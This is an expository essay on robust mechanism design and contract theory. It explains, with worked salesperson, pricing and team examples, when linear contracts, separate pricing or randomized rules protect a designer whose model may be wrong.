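# Simple Rules as Protection Against a Wrong Model in Economic Design

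## What a designer can get wrong, and what makes a rule simple or robust

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules for auctions, contracts, taxes and matching schemes. The designer, who chooses the rules, may be a firm, a regulator, a government, or an AI system acting for one of them. The rules form a mechanism, which turns what participants do or report into outcomes and payments. Economists have written such rules for real institutions since the 1990s. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li 2024) lists auctions of radio spectrum, the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs, school admissions, and the sale of Bank of England loans to financial institutions.

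A designer chooses a rule by predicting how people will respond to it, using a model that is partly wrong. Some rules look excellent only because of the model's errors. One proposed protection is to consider only simple rules, such as a flat commission, a single tax rate, or an auction whose terms fit on a page. Whether this works depends on what is wrong with the model and on what "simple" means, since people use the word in at least three ways.

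### Paying a salesperson

A firm cannot watch its salesperson work, so it pays her on results. Suppose the firm believes that she can either work hard or coast, and that hard work costs her the equivalent of $3,000 a quarter in effort. From old records it draws up the odds:

| Sales in the quarter | Chance if she works hard | Chance if she coasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| $50,000 (one order) | 60% | 30% |
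| $100,000 (two orders) | 30% | 20% |

Her pay cannot fall below zero, and both she and the firm care only about average money. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll 2018) gives the textbook answer, which is to pay only for the result that is the strongest sign of hard work. Here that result is sales of $50,000, which are twice as likely when she works hard, while sales of $100,000 are only one and a half times as likely. So the firm offers $10,000 for sales of exactly $50,000 and nothing for any other result. Hard work raises her chance of the bonus by 30 percentage points, worth $3,000 to her, which is just enough to get her to work hard. Sales then average $60,000 and pay averages $6,000, so the firm keeps $54,000 on average. A 12 per cent commission would also get her to work hard, but would leave the firm only $52,800.

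On paper, then, the odd-looking bonus wins by $1,200. No sales manager would sign it, because the salesperson can turn away the second order. Once she does, sales average $45,000, her pay rises to $9,000, and the firm keeps $36,000. Under the commission she has no reason to refuse an order and the firm still keeps its $52,800. (A contract that pays a fixed share of output is a linear contract, and Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, proved that one gives the best worst-case result when the employer knows only some of the things the employee can do.)

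The firm's mistake here is model misspecification, which more data of the same kind does not correct. Salespeople on salary or commission never had a reason to turn customers away, so even a century of their records would contain no case of it. More data would, however, correct sampling error. If the table is based on a dozen quarters, the true figure behind that 60 per cent might be 45.

New kinds of data can reveal that a model is misspecified. With the bonus in force, the firm would soon notice that it no longer had $100,000 quarters. *Stable Mechanisms* (2026) formalizes this as a test of whether the information a mechanism generates as it runs continues to justify using it. The bonus fails this test, but the firm has to lose some money to find that out.

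### Three meanings of "simple"

A rule can be simple in the sense that it has few adjustable numbers. The commission has one, the percentage, while the bonus has two, the sales target and the payment. When a designer fits a rule to data, this kind of simplicity matters most, because each extra number makes it easier to fit noise.

A rule can also be simple in the sense of being detail-free, which means the designer does not need to know participants' beliefs or the distribution of their values. A pay contract is detail-free if the firm does not need to know the odds in the table. The bonus falls far short of this, however short the contract, because its target comes straight from those odds. The commission is only half detail-free, because the firm can decide to pay a share of sales without the table but needs the table to arrive at 12 per cent.

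A rule may also be simple in the sense that outsiders can easily read and check it. The other two kinds of simplicity do not guarantee this. The clearinghouse for medical graduates used to run an algorithm whose only inputs were ranked lists from students and hospitals, with no estimate of anyone's beliefs. Yet the clearinghouse wrongly told students that they did best by ranking jobs honestly. Google made the same false claim about its early advertising auctions. Li judges both to be genuine mistakes, and if the operators misread their own rules, outsiders had little chance of reading them correctly. When participants can see for themselves that honesty is their best strategy, they do not have to trust the designer. Li divides the work of seeing this into thinking through rivals' unseen moves, planning one's own later moves, and reasoning about what others believe. A mechanism can make one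 of these easy and another hard.

People who call optimal rules "complex" often mix these meanings. In *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design*, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2019) list excessive demands for communication, computation and information among the usual faults. A redesign can fix one of these without fixing the others.

Robustness means good performance when the model is wrong. Carroll's survey points out that it has no necessary logical relation to either simplicity or freedom from detail. For example, lawyers make software licences robust by listing many contingencies, which also makes the licences complicated. Carroll also warns that although many papers on robust design arrive at a simple rule, this may only be because theorists find simple results easier to publish.

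### The Wilson doctrine

Economists usually trace the search for detail-free rules to Robert Wilson's 1987 chapter, *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*. Among other topics, Wilson examined whether familiar trading rules, such as auctions in which both buyers and sellers submit offers, are efficient across a wide class of environments. He thought game theory was strong in analysing trading rules because a market's rules really are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. He thought it was weak when it assumed that private matters, such as one trader's estimate of what another is willing to pay, are also common knowledge. Wilson wrote that "only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality."

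Economists turned this into the Wilson doctrine, the demand that a mechanism not depend on fine details of the market. But in the passage, Wilson was asking theorists to assume less about what players know of one another, and an analysis that does so could still recommend a rule that contains many numbers specific to one market. Carroll calls the attribution murky and reports that Wilson agrees with the doctrine in spirit but was surprised to receive credit for it.

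Two lines of work grew from the idea. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, took literally Wilson's complaint that the field assumed too much common knowledge, and studied mechanisms while allowing for a much richer range of beliefs among participants. Other theorists, including Carroll, stopped attaching probabilities to some of what the designer does not know and judged each rule by its worst possible outcome.

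### Three standards of robustness

The literature has three definitions of "how badly." Let S be the set of situations the designer considers possible. Let V(r, s) be what rule r delivers on average in situation s, and let B(s) be the most any available rule could deliver if the designer knew s was the true situation.

| Standard | Formula for a rule r | The designer wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case guarantee (max-min value) | the minimum of V(r, s) over all s in S | as high as possible |
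| Worst-case ratio | the minimum of V(r, s) ÷ B(s) over all s in S | as high as possible |
| Worst-case regret | the maximum of B(s) − V(r, s) over all s in S | as low as possible |

Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, explains why the choice of standard matters. The worst-case guarantee depends on situations where there is little to gain under any rule, while regret depends on those where there is most to lose. The ratio standard requires the same proportion of what is achievable in every situation. In one pricing problem, the three standards lead to three different rules. The benchmark B(s) is modest because even its informed designer faces people who may shirk or lie. Comparing a rule with this benchmark therefore measures the loss from the designer's ignorance, not the loss from bad incentives.

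Hartline prefers the ratio wherever the stakes could be of any size. Every guarantee shrinks towards zero as the stakes do, and regret has no upper limit as the stakes grow, so neither standard can be used to distinguish a good rule from a bad one. The usual objection to the ratio is that it depends on where zero is set, because adding a constant to someone's payoff changes the ratio but not their behaviour. Hartline answers that auctions and exchanges have a natural zero, which is no sale. That seems right for auctions but is less convincing for the firm above, which would earn $35,000 a quarter from an unpaid, coasting salesperson.

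All three standards depend on S, and the designer can get S wrong too. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, show that many published worst-case rules lose their guarantee at distributions only slightly outside S. Such a rule is fitted to a worst case in which all the probability sits on a few exact points, so a small shift in those points can destroy the guarantee. They call these mechanisms "simple but fragile". Brooks and Du are more hopeful. They argue that designing for the most challenging environments tends to produce simple rules that also work well in other environments, at least where the uncertainty concerns participants' information. The disagreement is partly about which sets S a designer can defend.

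Another objection is that hardly anyone maximises a worst case. Carroll replies that hardly anyone holds a complete set of probabilities and maximises an average either. Both assumptions approximate something harder to model.

### What a restriction costs and what it saves

Most designers test candidate rules in a model, often a simulator (a computer model of a population or an economy), and choose the one that scores best. They do not compute worst cases. An inequality shows how restricting the candidates to simple rules can help these designers.

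Call the set of rules the designer may choose from the rule class, C. It might be all commissions, or all linear tax schedules. Let V(r) be the true value of rule r and W(r) its value in the simulator. Three rules matter:

- a, the truly best rule of all, inside C or outside it;
- c, the truly best rule within C;
- m, the rule within C that scores highest in the simulator, which is the one the designer adopts.

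Let G be the largest gap between V(r) and W(r), in either direction, over all the rules in C. The designer's loss is V(a) − V(m). Adding and subtracting V(c) splits it:

V(a) − V(m) = [V(a) − V(c)] + [V(c) − V(m)]

The bracket V(a) − V(c) is the cost of restriction. To bound the other bracket, add and subtract the simulated values of c and m:

V(c) − V(m) = [V(c) − W(c)] + [W(c) − W(m)] + [W(m) − V(m)]

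The outer brackets are each at most G, by the definition of G. The middle bracket is zero or negative, because m has the highest simulated score in C. So V(c) − V(m) is at most 2G, and

V(a) − V(m) ≤ [V(a) − V(c)] + 2G

The loss is at most the cost of restriction plus twice the model gap. Removing rules from C can never lower the cost of restriction or raise the model gap.

The salesperson example illustrates both parts. Given that she can turn away orders, the best possible contract pays her $7,500 whenever she sells anything, and the firm keeps $53,250. Restricting the firm to commissions costs it $450. The model gap over commissions is zero because no commission gives her a reason to refuse an order, so leaving that option out of the model does no harm. If the firm is instead restricted to bonuses for sales of exactly $50,000, the cost of restriction is $15,000 and the model gap is at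 least $18,000, the difference between the $54,000 the firm expected and the $36,000 it got. This class, like commissions, has only one adjustable number, the size of the bonus, so counting adjustable numbers does not distinguish the two classes.

With no restriction at all the firm picks the same $10,000 bonus and loses $17,250 against the best contract. This was not bad luck. Write the simulator's overstatement of a rule as E(r) = W(r) − V(r). Since W(m) is at least W(c), it follows that

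E(m) − E(c) ≥ V(c) − V(m)

The simulator overstates the value of the adopted rule by more than it overstates the value of the best rule in the class, and the difference is at least as large as the designer's loss within the class. This can happen even if the simulator is unbiased on average and understates as many rules as it overstates, because a search for the highest score picks from the overstated ones. A wider search finds more of them, so the problem grows when an AI planner can try millions of rules.

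In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) observed this in small artificial decision problems with ten states and two actions. Their planner used a model estimated from 2 to 20 observations of each action in each state. They varied the size of the rule class by changing how far ahead the planner looked. A planner with no foresight has one candidate policy, while with enough foresight at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal. As the planner looked further ahead, its results kept improving in the estimated model, but in the real environment they improved and then got worse. With more data, the decline began at a longer planning horizon. Jiang and colleagues also proved a bound with the same two parts, in which the part due to the estimated model shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of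 observations.

The only error in that experiment is sampling error. *Who should be treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2017) studies how to use experimental data to choose whom to treat, for example with job training, and its main guarantee also covers only sampling error. Kitagawa and Tetenov accept that law, ethics or politics may limit the class of rules, and they measure loss against the best rule in that class, so they don't count the loss from restricting the class. The remaining loss falls at the same square-root rate. But they assume that the people the rule will apply to have the same distribution of characteristics and responses as the people in the sample. The firm's bonus breaks this kind of assumption, because the bonus itself changed what the salesperson did.

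The model gap G is therefore at most the sum of a sampling part, which data removes, and a misspecification part, which remains however much data the designer has. Shrinking the rule class reduces the misspecification part only if it excludes the rules that the model gets wrong. Otherwise, the designer incurs the cost of restriction without reducing that error. The inequality also gives only an upper bound, and lowering the bound does not guarantee a smaller loss in every case. We can still use it to examine theorems, simulations and real auctions by asking when simplicity reduces twice the model gap by more than it adds to the cost of restriction.

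## Theorems in which the simplest rule gives the best worst-case guarantee

In some theorems, the designer may choose any rule, however complicated, and the rule with the highest worst-case guarantee is still simple. The best known of these theorems is about pay.

Firms often pay a fixed share of sales or profit, while textbook models recommend a different payment for each possible result. In a 1987 passage that Carroll quotes, Holmström and Milgrom attributed the popularity of these linear contracts to their "great robustness". They doubted that a traditional Bayesian model, in which the designer assigns probabilities to everything it does not know, could show this robustness effectively. Their own model did lead to a linear contract, but Carroll traces that result to an assumption that makes the best incentives going forward the same at every moment, whatever has happened so far. Carroll's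 2015 model does not use such probabilities.

### Carroll's model and an example

A firm hires a worker, who chooses an action. Each action has a nonnegative cost to her, c, and leads to each possible output y with some probability. The lowest possible output is zero. The firm sees only the output, so its contract is a function w(y) that sets her pay for each output. As with the salesperson, pay can never fall below zero (limited liability) and both sides care only about averages (risk neutrality). The worker picks the action with the highest average pay minus cost, breaking ties in the firm's favor.

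The firm knows some of her actions, and at least one of them produces more on average than it costs. She may also have any other actions, and the firm has no idea how likely they are. The firm judges a contract by its worst-case guarantee over every set of actions that includes the known ones.

Suppose the firm knows of one productive action, which costs the worker 25 and yields 200 half the time and nothing otherwise. She can also do nothing at no cost. If these are her only options, the firm should pay her 50 for a success and nothing for a failure. Her average pay of 25 just covers her cost, and the firm keeps 75 on average.

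Suppose she also has a free action that the firm did not foresee, with one chance in a thousand of success. It earns her 0.05 on average, while the known action earns her nothing after its cost, so she takes the free action and the firm's average profit drops from 75 to 0.15. That profit approaches zero as the chance of success does, so the contract's guarantee is zero. Paying 51 instead of 50 raises the guarantee only to about 1.5.

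If the firm instead pays half of output, the known action leaves the worker 50 − 25 = 25. She will switch only to an action that leaves her at least 25. Because no action has a negative cost, her average pay from that action must also be at least 25. The firm keeps the other half of output, so it also gets at least 25 on average.

Paying 50 out of 200 is itself a linear contract, with a share of 25 per cent. The tailored contract fails because its share is too small, not because it has the wrong shape.

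| Worker's share | Profit if the firm knows every action | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 0 |
| 30% | 70 | 11.7 |
| 40% | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 23.3 |
| 75% | 25 | 16.7 |

If its model is right, the firm gives up 25 in profit by choosing the half share. With a 40 per cent share, it gives up only 15 and still secures nine-tenths of the best guarantee.

### The guarantee and the best share

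Let α be the worker's share. Let U(w) be the most she can earn under contract w, after costs, from the actions the firm knows. Whatever she actually does:

1. her average pay is at least her average pay minus her cost, because the cost is not negative;
2. her average pay minus her cost is at least U(w), because she could have taken a known action;
3. the firm's average profit is (1 − α)/α times her average pay, because the two of them split output in that proportion.

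Together these give

profit ≥ [(1 − α)/α] × U(w)

The bound is exact, since a free unknown action that pays her barely more than U(w) would push the firm down to it.

With one productive known action, of average output e and cost c, U(w) is αe − c, and the guarantee becomes

(1 − α)(e − c/α) = e + c − αe − c/α

Its derivative with respect to α is c/α² − e, which is zero at

α = √(c/e)

The guarantee at that share is (√e − √c)². With e = 100 and c = 25, the best share is one half and the guarantee is 25. A firm that knows several actions picks the one with the largest √e − √c and sets the share for that action.

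The formula favours a different commission for the salesperson who could turn away orders. In that example, a 12 per cent commission held up against the one surprise considered. Against every possible surprise, it guarantees the firm only $30,800, less than the $35,000 the firm could count on by paying her nothing and accepting little effort. A share of about 22 per cent gives the highest guarantee, about $36,200. If the firm's original model is right, the firm earns about $46,600 with that share instead of $52,800.

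A fixed share works because it ties the firm's payoff to the worker's. The firm knows only that the worker will not accept less than her known actions already give her. Under a fixed share, this minimum payoff for her also guarantees the firm a minimum. She can still save effort, however. In the worst case under the half share, she switches from an action that costs her 25 to a free one that leaves her no better off, and the firm's profit falls from 50 to 25.

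### Why no other contract guarantees more

Carroll proved that no contract with fixed terms, whatever its shape, has a higher guarantee than the best linear one. For any such contract, he constructs a linear one that guarantees at least as much.

Suppose an output of 150 is also possible, although the known action never produces it, and the firm pays a bonus of 100 for any output of 150 or more. As long as the worker takes the known action, this bonus pays her exactly the same as the half share.

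Each action corresponds to a point on a graph, with its average output on the horizontal axis and its average pay on the vertical axis. This point is a weighted average of points on the contract's graph, so it lies in the graph's convex hull, the set of all such averages. The worker accepts only points at height U(w) or above. She could choose any point above that height, because she might have an action that produces it with no effort. The firm's guarantee is therefore the lowest profit among the points of the hull at height U(w) or above.

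If the guarantee is positive, the lowest-profit point, Q, lies exactly at height U(w), because mixing a little zero output into a higher point would lower the firm's profit further. Under the bonus, U(w) is 25, and Q corresponds to a free action that yields 150 a quarter of the time and zero otherwise. Average output is 37.5 and average pay is 25, so the firm keeps 12.5.

The supporting line is a straight line through Q. The contract's whole graph lies on or below it, and every point that would give the worker more than U(w) and the firm less than its guarantee lies on the other side. Such a line exists because the two regions are convex and do not overlap. Apart from a few special cases that Carroll handles separately, its slope is between zero and one, so the firm's profit rises with the worker's pay along the line. For the bonus, the line runs from the origin through the point where output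 is 150 and pay is 100, so its slope is two-thirds.

The line itself can now serve as a new contract, w′(y) = αy + β. It pays at least as much as the old contract at every output, so U(w′) is at least U(w), and the worker's average pay never falls below U(w). If average pay equals U(w), the firm's profit under the new contract equals the old guarantee, and if average pay is higher, so is profit. The new contract therefore guarantees the firm at least as much profit as the old one. The constant β is not negative, because the line lies on or above a contract that never pays less than zero. Removing β leaves a linear contract, which saves the firm money without changing any of the worker's choices.

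In the example, suppose the firm replaces the bonus with a two-thirds share for the worker. The worker nets 41.7 from the known action, and the firm is guaranteed half that, 20.8, compared with 12.5 under the bonus. Cutting the worker's share to one half raises the firm's guarantee to 25.

*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses linear programming to shorten this argument. It also breaks ties against the firm, which leaves the best guarantee unchanged.

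Other contracts can match the best linear contract's guarantee. For example, one that pays 100 for an output of exactly 200 and nothing for 150 also guarantees the firm 25. Carroll shows that such ties disappear if every known action, apart from doing nothing, can lead to every possible output. A firm that picks its share at random can do strictly better than any fixed contract, which complicates the claim that robustness leads to simplicity.

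### Supervisors, teams and experts

Few contracts involve just one firm and one worker. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, replace the worker with a counterparty of any internal structure, such as a supplier with its own staff. For each contract, the firm lists every distribution of output that might follow. Two conditions on these lists ensure that a linear contract is at least as good as any other:

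- *Richness*: if the counterparty might respond with some distribution of output, it might also respond with any other that has the same average output and earns it at least as much.
- *Responsiveness*: suppose a new contract pays at least as much on average for everything the counterparty might have done under the old one, and no more for something it would not have done. Then it still will not do that thing.

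Richness makes irregular contracts risky because the counterparty may find whatever way of producing a given output pays best. Responsiveness ensures that the counterparty reacts sensibly when the firm makes the contract linear. Walton and Carroll also prove a partial converse. Under a stronger form of Richness, if Responsiveness fails between contracts that matter, then some nonlinear contract gives a better worst-case guarantee than every linear one for some values that the firm could place on the outputs.

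In one example, a firm pays a supervisor, who in turn pays a worker, and the firm does not know all the worker's possible actions. A linear contract is best if the supervisor knows them all, or may at least know more than the firm does. It may not be best if the supervisor knows only what the firm knows and also plans for the worst case. For instance, the worker may be known to be able to produce 75 at a cost of 32, 105 at a cost of 50, or nothing at no cost. The best linear contract gives the supervisor two-thirds of output and guarantees the firm 5. Paying the supervisor 70 for an output of 105, and nothing for any other output, guarantees the firm about 5.42. Under the linear contract the supervisor prefers to aim for 75, and paying nothing for 75 leads the supervisor to give the worker stronger incentives. The gain is small, but it shows that the theorem can fail when a layer of management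 is added.

In *Robust Incentives for Teams*, Dai and Toikka (2022) study a firm that does not know everything its team members can do, including what they can do to one another, though the members do. A contract that sets members' interests against each other can never guarantee the firm more than paying nobody would. The paper's 2017 working version illustrates this with a tournament in which the higher producer of two wins a bonus. Suppose each has an unforeseen, effortless way to come out ahead at the other's expense, such as claiming credit for the other's work, and nothing gets produced if both use it. Both will use it, so the firm pays the bonus and gets no output. The best guarantee comes from giving each member a fixed share of the value the team produces. In a partnership that must divide exactly what it earns, this amounts to profit-sharing.

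Team members still free-ride when they share output, because each bears the whole cost of her own effort but receives only part of the result. With one worker, the firm can guarantee itself a profit whenever a known action produces more than it costs. With a team, it can do so only if average output exceeds the square of the sum of the square roots of the members' costs. For example, if two members' efforts cost 25 each, or 50 in total, their average output must exceed 100.

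A firm may also pay an expert for information without knowing all the ways the expert could gather it. Carroll reports in *Robust Incentives for Effort* that the best contract is then a more complicated variant of a linear one. The firm takes the decision the expert recommends, but it pays the expert a share of what the best option from a shorter list would have earned, plus a term that depends on how events turned out. The shorter list lets the firm reduce that term without pushing pay below zero.

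### When only averages are known

In another group of theorems, the firm knows every action, what each one costs, and how much it produces on average, but not how output varies around that average. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved in 2019 that a linear contract again gives the best worst-case guarantee. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) presents this result alongside Carroll's.

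Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, gives a short argument for the case where output is a single number. The firm cannot rule out that every action leads only to the lowest or the highest possible output. If so, any contract pays the same as the straight line between its payments at those two outputs. The line's average payment depends only on average output, so the firm earns the same from the line whatever the true distributions are. The original contract therefore cannot guarantee the firm more than the line does. Zuo's main result extends this to jobs with several tasks, where the best contract pays a fixed rate for each measure of performance and the rates may differ.

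In the earlier example, the best share is different under this kind of ignorance. If the firm knows that the worker's only options are to do nothing or to produce 100 on average at a cost of 25, then a 25 per cent share guarantees it 75, however output varies. The same share guaranteed the firm nothing when the worker might have had actions it didn't know about. The best contract is linear in both theorems, so a firm that knows only that linear contracts are robust still does not know whether to offer a quarter or a half.

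### Selling goods separately

Carroll (2017), in *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, reaches a similar conclusion about a seller with several goods. The seller knows the distribution of buyers' values for each good but not how those values are related across goods, such as whether buyers who would pay a lot for one good would also pay a lot for another. The seller may use any scheme, including bundles, discounts and lotteries. The best worst-case guarantee comes from selling each good separately at the price that would be best if it were the only good.

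Suppose a seller has two goods, and for each good, half of buyers value it at $10 and the other half at $30. Pricing each good at $30 brings in an average of $30 per buyer, $15 from each good, however the values are related. A bundle priced at $40 brings in $40 per buyer if everyone who values one good at $30 values the other at $10, because every buyer then takes it. If the same buyers value both goods at $30, only half buy the bundle, and it brings in an average of $20 per buyer.

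Separate prices yield the same revenue under every correlation. To prove that they give the best guarantee, Carroll also has to rule out a bundle that earns more under every correlation. The proof constructs a pattern of values for which no scheme beats separate sales. In the example, one such pattern is when the same people value both goods highly.

### How far "linear is robust" holds

The pay theorem depends on limited liability. If the worker could lose money, the firm would sell her the whole business. In the example, it could charge her 75 and let her keep all the output. She would accept, because the known action is worth 75 to her after its cost, and the firm would get 75 whatever other actions were available to her. Carroll notes that a minimum payment other than zero only adds a fixed sum to the share.

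The case for paying a fixed percentage also depends on risk neutrality. If both sides dislike risk and the firm knows how much, the contract with the best worst-case guarantee makes one side's utility a linear function of the other's. In money terms, that contract is usually a curve rather than a fixed percentage.

Carroll calls it unrealistic that the worker might produce large amounts at no cost, and shows that the theorem does not need this assumption. A linear contract is still best if the firm knows a minimum cost for each level of average output, as long as this minimum rises at a constant or increasing rate. But if the firm also knows that steady output costs more than erratic output, the best contract can include the square of output. More knowledge can thus make the best worst-case rule more complicated. The theorem can also fail if the unknown actions are not varied enough, such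 as when the firm considers only actions close to those it knows. It therefore applies to firms that may have missed something large, and is of little use to a firm whose model is only slightly wrong. It also does not help a firm whose worker could take all the output for herself, because no contract then guarantees the firm anything.

Dütting and colleagues report that when the model is right, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one, where n is the number of possible actions. Gaps that large require many actions with widely spread costs and outputs. In their three-action example, the best contract earns 3.5 and the best linear one earns 3.

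The theorem also assumes that the firm's information is correct. The best share depends on the cost and average output of a known action, so the linear contract is not detail-free, and neither was the 12 per cent commission. If the action in the example actually costs 50, not 25, the half share only just covers the worker's cost, and its guarantee falls to zero. The same applies to separate prices, which the seller calculates from the distribution of values for each good. Both rules protect the designer against ignorance of some facts but not against errors about others.

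Read literally, Carroll's result describes risk-neutral contract writers who maximise their worst-case payoff. He thinks a "fuzzier story" may be nearer the truth, in which people who cannot write down or solve their full problem settle for a contract that does reasonably well across a range of rough models. Many contracts would meet that standard, and linear ones stand out because they offer the best guarantee. This looser reading is more believable, but it explains why people pay shares and not which share they choose.

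He also warns economists against using the theorem to justify a common kind of applied model, which assumes that the firm knows everything the worker can do but allows only linear contracts, to keep the mathematics manageable. The best linear contract for a firm with full knowledge is generally not the one with the best guarantee. In the example, the firm in such a model would choose the 25 per cent share, which guarantees nothing.

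## Theorems in which the best worst-case rule is complex or random

Carroll's theorem about pay assumes that the firm judges contracts by an absolute guarantee, offers fixed terms instead of drawing them at random, and guards against one particular range of surprises. Changing any of these assumptions can lead to a complex or random rule that few firms would publish.

### One price under three standards

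Hartline considers a seller with one item and one buyer. The seller knows only that the buyer's value for the item lies between $1 and $h. The seller may post a fixed price or draw one at random. Suppose h is 100.

A fixed price of $1 gives the seller the best worst-case guarantee. The buyer always accepts, and no rule can guarantee more, because the item may be worth only $1 to the buyer. But if the buyer would have paid $100, the seller collects a hundredth of that and has a regret of $99.

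No other fixed price has a better worst-case ratio, since any price above $1 earns nothing from a buyer who values the item at $1. A random price does better. The best one follows

probability that the price is at most p = (1 + ln p) ÷ (1 + ln h), for p between 1 and h

With h = 100, the price is exactly $1 with probability 1 ÷ (1 + ln 100), or about 0.18, and it is below about $6 half the time. Above $1, the density at price p is 0.18/p, so each price contributes p × 0.18/p = 0.18 to average revenue if the buyer accepts it. A buyer with value v accepts every price up to v, so the seller earns 0.18v on average, and the ratio is 0.18 for every buyer. To show that no rule has a better ratio, Hartline constructs a distribution of buyers for which every price has an average ratio of 0.18.

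The lowest regret also requires a random price, but a much higher one. The seller draws it from between about $36.80 (h/e) and $100, with density 1/p. A buyer whose value v is above $36.80 pays v − $36.80 on average, so the regret is $36.80. A buyer with a lower value never buys, so the regret is at most $36.80. The best fixed price under this standard is $50, with a regret of $50.

| Rule, with h = 100 | Lowest average revenue | Lowest ratio | Largest regret |
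|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $1 | 1 | 0.01 | 99 |
| Random price with the best ratio | 0.18 | 0.18 | 82.2 |
| Fixed price of $50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Random price with the lowest regret | 0 | 0 | 36.8 |

The seller knows equally little in every row, so whether the best rule is simple depends only on the standard of robustness. Hartline's preferred standard, the ratio, is one of the two under which the best rule is a lottery. Both lotteries are simple in that each has one adjustable number, h, and neither requires the seller to know how buyers' values are distributed. But the seller cannot quote customers a single price.

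### Drawing the worker's share at random

In Carroll's setting, randomising helps even under the absolute guarantee. Kambhampati (2022) proved in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that whenever the best linear contract pays a positive share, the firm can raise its guarantee by tossing a coin to choose between that share and a slightly smaller one.

For the worker whose known action costs her 25 and produces 100 on average, the best fixed share was one half. It guaranteed the firm 25, because she might have a free action that produces only 50. Under a 45 per cent share, the worst case is a free action that produces 44.4, and the firm keeps 24.4. If the firm instead tosses a coin between the two shares, a worker who has both free actions always takes the more productive one because it pays her more, so output is 50 under either share. The firm keeps 25 half the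 time and 27.5 the other half, which raises its guarantee to 26.25.

Kambhampati and colleagues found the best gamble of all. They first showed that a firm randomising among any finite number of contracts can replace each one with a linear contract, keep the same probabilities, and guarantee itself at least as much. The case for linear pay therefore survives, since the worker need only ever see a fixed share. But the best gamble draws that share from a continuum, which runs from zero up to a top share t:

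probability that the share is at most α = ln(1 − α) ÷ ln(1 − t)

This formula makes the density at share α proportional to 1/(1 − α). The firm keeps a fraction 1 − α of output at that share, so the two factors cancel, and its average profit is the integral of the worker's average output over shares from zero to t, divided by −ln(1 − t). The worker's earnings after costs rise with her share at a rate equal to her output, so the integral is at least what she earns at share t. She can always earn at least U(t) at that share from the actions the firm knows. The firm is therefore guaranteed an average profit of U(t)/(−ln(1 − t)), and it chooses t to maximise this guarantee.

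In the example, the best top share is about 62 per cent and the guarantee is 38.2, compared with 25 for the best fixed share. If the firm's original model is right, its average profit is still 38.2, whereas a fixed half share would have earned 50. The average is lower because the firm draws a share below 25 per cent about 30 per cent of the time, and the worker then does nothing.

Kambhampati and colleagues examine how the gain depends on the cost of the one known action. Their formulas give these results when average output is 100:

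| Cost of the known action | Best fixed share | Its guarantee | Top share in the best gamble | Its guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 25 | 62% | 38.2 |
| 50 | 71% | 8.6 | 81% | 18.7 |
| 90 | 95% | 0.26 | 98% | 2.0 |

When the cost is 50, the firm has about a 27 per cent chance of drawing a share above the best fixed one, and the worker then chooses an action at least as productive as she would have chosen under the fixed share. Randomising therefore does more than reduce her pay. As the cost approaches the value of output, the ratio between the two guarantees grows without limit, but both guarantees shrink towards zero. In the last row, randomising multiplies the guarantee nearly eightfold but adds less than 2 to it.

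### Why the timing of the draw matters

Randomising helps only if the unknown facts are settled before anyone sees the draw. In the coin toss, the firm gained because the worker had the same set of free actions whichever share came up. If the worker's options could depend on the share, the firm would face the worst set of options for each one. It would then get the average of 25 and 24.4, which is less than it gets by always paying half.

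Which order is realistic depends on the case. Kambhampati and colleagues find it reasonable to assume that a lottery held just before the firm makes its offer does not affect who the worker is or what technology exists. This assumption suits a new employee, whose tricks are already fixed when she gets the offer. It is less convincing for a tax code that stays in force for years while advisers design schemes around its published terms. A designer who expects the unknown factors to change in response to the announced rule faces Carroll's problem again, where the best fixed contract cannot be improved.

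Randomizing also does no better than a fixed contract if the firm draws the share after the worker has acted, because a worker who cares about averages responds to the average share. The firm has to draw the share after the worker's options are settled but before she chooses among them.

This makes a random contract awkward to publish and check. The firm can announce the odds in advance without weakening its guarantee, which already allows for the worst set of actions given those odds. It cannot announce the share until the worker's options are settled. Afterwards, an auditor sees only one share, perhaps 26 per cent, and cannot tell whether the firm drew it honestly or chose it by trusting a model in which the best share is 25 per cent. Kambhampati and colleagues prove that the firm does not need to commit to the lottery, because against the worst set of actions it earns the same from every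 share it might draw. But a firm that believes its own model would want to redraw any high share. To check the lottery, the auditor would have to watch the draw or collect the results of many draws, and accept that identical workers may receive 10 and 60 per cent.

### Debt contracts for a worker who searches

The best fixed contract may also not be linear if the firm faces a different kind of uncertainty. In *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025), the worker can try several projects one after another, paying a cost for each, and then hands over a single result. The firm knows one of her projects and, as in Carroll's model, wants a guarantee that holds whatever others she has. The best guarantee comes from a debt contract, under which the firm keeps everything up to a threshold and the worker keeps the rest.

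Suppose the known project is the same action as before, which costs 25 and yields 200 half the time. The best threshold is 150, so a success pays her 50, just enough to cover her cost on average. The firm is guaranteed 75, which is all the project can produce after its cost. The best linear contract, again a half share, guarantees only 50. To see why, suppose she also has a free, safe project worth slightly more than 100. Under the half share it gives her slightly more than 50 for certain, and a half chance of raising that to 100 is no longer worth a cost of 25. She stops there, and the firm gets about 50. Under the debt contract, the safe project pays her nothing, so she still has reason to try the risky one. (She is only just willing to do so, but a small change to the terms fixes this and costs the firm almost nothing.)

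In Carroll's model, a payment of 50 for a success guarantees the firm nothing, because the worker might prefer a long shot that takes no effort to the known project. A worker who can try projects one after another can take the long shot, fail, and then try the known project. The danger for the firm then is instead that a safe, mediocre result ends her search early. To choose a contract, the firm therefore needs to know whether the worker can try more than one option, not just that she has some it doesn't know about.

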